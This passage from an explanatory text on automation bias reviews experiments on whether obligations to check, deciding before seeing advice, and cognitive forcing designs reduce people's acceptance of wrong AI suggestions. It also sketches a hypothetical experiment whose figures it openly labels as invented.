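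In both Skitka's and Kupfer's experiments, an obligation to check had no clear effect, while an explanation of what could go wrong had at least some effect. The earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile may explain why. Telling people to check doesn't change the time and effort a check takes or the loss it can prevent, unless they expect a penalty for disobeying. Telling them about errors can raise their estimate of how often the aid is wrong, which makes a check seem more worthwhile. However, both explanations came with an order to check, so neither experiment shows the effect of the explanation alone.

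Lyell and colleagues told every student in the prescribing experiment to double-check, so the high error rate does not show that the instruction is useless. Without it, the rate might have been even higher.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see the advice first may stop looking at the evidence, or look at it with the answer already in mind. Having them judge first could prevent both. In the experiments on diagnosing patients and identifying aircraft, everyone judged before receiving advice, so those studies cannot show what difference the order makes.

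*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this order and two other ways of making people think before they accept a suggestion. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten options.

A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised in the photograph and suggested replacements, with estimates of flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction. In a quarter of the scored questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. The photograph was always on the screen, so a participant could catch the mistake by checking the AI's list against the photograph.

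Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately, and one of them added a note when the AI was uncertain. In the three "cognitive forcing" designs, participants answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. Each participant used two of these designs. The experiment also included a condition without AI.

When the AI was wrong, participants identified the main source of carbohydrates as follows:

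| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

Compared with unaided participants, wrong advice lowered the share of correct answers by 41 percentage points in the ordinary designs and by 22 in the forcing designs, so forcing people to pause removed a little under half of the harm. Some of the 48% who chose the AI's ingredient in the forcing designs might have chosen it without help, so that figure does not measure the harm.

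With the forcing designs, participants seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad, though they probably also became somewhat more reluctant to take advice in general. Over all questions, they found the right ingredient 56% of the time with the ordinary designs and 57% with the forcing designs. Since a quarter of the questions had wrong advice, these published averages imply that accuracy on the questions with correct advice was about 72% and 67%. The forcing designs reduced agreement with wrong advice by 16 percentage points, but reduced accuracy with correct advice by only about five.

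It is harder to tell which step improved, because Buçinca and colleagues measured people's answers but not where they looked. In the ordinary designs, some participants may have copied the AI's choice without examining the photograph. When participants had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, they had little to do but look at the photograph. When they had to answer first, they had to decide from the photograph alone, which may have led them to examine it more closely. They had also already formed an opinion, so accepting a different suggestion meant changing their minds.

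In the design with the button, participants who never clicked it never saw the wrong suggestion, so the design could reduce errors without improving anyone's use of the evidence. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs and combined them for the main comparison. The drop from 64% to 48% is therefore not an estimate of the effect of deciding first alone.

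Having participants answer before they see the advice could still test discounting much more directly. If they first choose the right ingredient and then switch to the AI's wrong one, they have probably looked at the relevant part of the photograph and recognised what it showed. If they give both answers within a minute, they have less time to change their minds for other reasons than in the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, where the answers came two weeks apart. Researchers could measure how often people change their minds for other reasons by having a control group answer twice without advice.

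Even then, switching would not always be a mistake in reasoning. Without AI, participants found the right ingredient in 42% of all questions, while the AI was right in 75%. Someone with little confidence in their first answer had good reason to adopt the AI's. Participants would have found the right ingredient more often by always following the AI than they did with either type of design. To show discounting, an experimenter would need people who were confident in a correct answer and knew how reliable the AI was.

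The results for different kinds of people also count against a simple lack of effort as the cause. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoyed demanding mental work. If the forcing designs worked by making lazy people think, those who enjoyed such work least should have gained most. But when the AI was wrong, the share who found the right ingredient rose about as much among those who enjoyed such work more (from 8% to 29%) as among the rest (from 9% to 26%). For the whole task, which included finding the best replacement, the improvement was significant only among those who enjoyed such work more.

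### Putting the evidence in front of everyone

The most direct test of processing failure is to have the evidence against the advice already open for every participant, so that no error can result from leaving it closed. If participants still make more errors than people without the aid, the extra errors must arise after the evidence is opened.

Buçinca and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test, because every participant had the photograph on the screen. The ordinary designs still reduced correct answers by 41 points when the AI was wrong, so access to the evidence does not by itself prevent the errors. But some participants may not have looked at the photograph, so the drop could reflect too little checking as well as failure to process what they saw.

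Skitka's written scenarios ensured that students had understood what the gauges showed, so they tested only how students weighed that evidence. They do not give a commission error rate that can be compared with those from the flight simulations, because none of the scenarios had gauges that were always right.

None of these experiments cleanly isolates processing failure. Buçinca and colleagues ensured too little, since participants could ignore the photograph, while Skitka ensured too much. An experiment could cover the steps between them by randomly assigning people to different degrees of exposure. In AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system, the results for a wrong diagnosis might look like this (the figures are invented):

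| What the experimenter requires | Share who order the wrong repair |
|---|---|
| Participants open the readings if they wish | 60% |
| All the necessary readings open automatically | 45% |
| Participants must also type in each reading | 25% |
| Participants must also state whether the readings fit the diagnosis | 15% |
| Participants work without the aid | 10% |

Opening the readings automatically prevents 15 percentage points of error, so these errors depended on participants not having opened them. Requiring participants to type the readings in prevents another 20 points, which suggests that many had not looked at the open readings or had not registered them. An eye tracker could distinguish these two explanations. Requiring participants to relate the readings to the diagnosis prevents another 10 points. The 15% who still order the wrong repair include people who misjudge the readings,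 as some do without the aid, and people who recognise the contradiction but follow the aid. Their answers about whether the readings fit the diagnosis could distinguish the two groups.

The requirements might change how people think. Typing in a number takes attention, but it also implies that the number is important, so participants may give it more weight. To test this, the experimenter could have another group type in readings irrelevant to the diagnosis. If their errors also fell, the extra work would have made them more cautious in general. The experiment would also need to include some correct diagnoses, because a requirement that makes people reject every diagnosis would reduce commission errors to zero without improving their use of the evidence.
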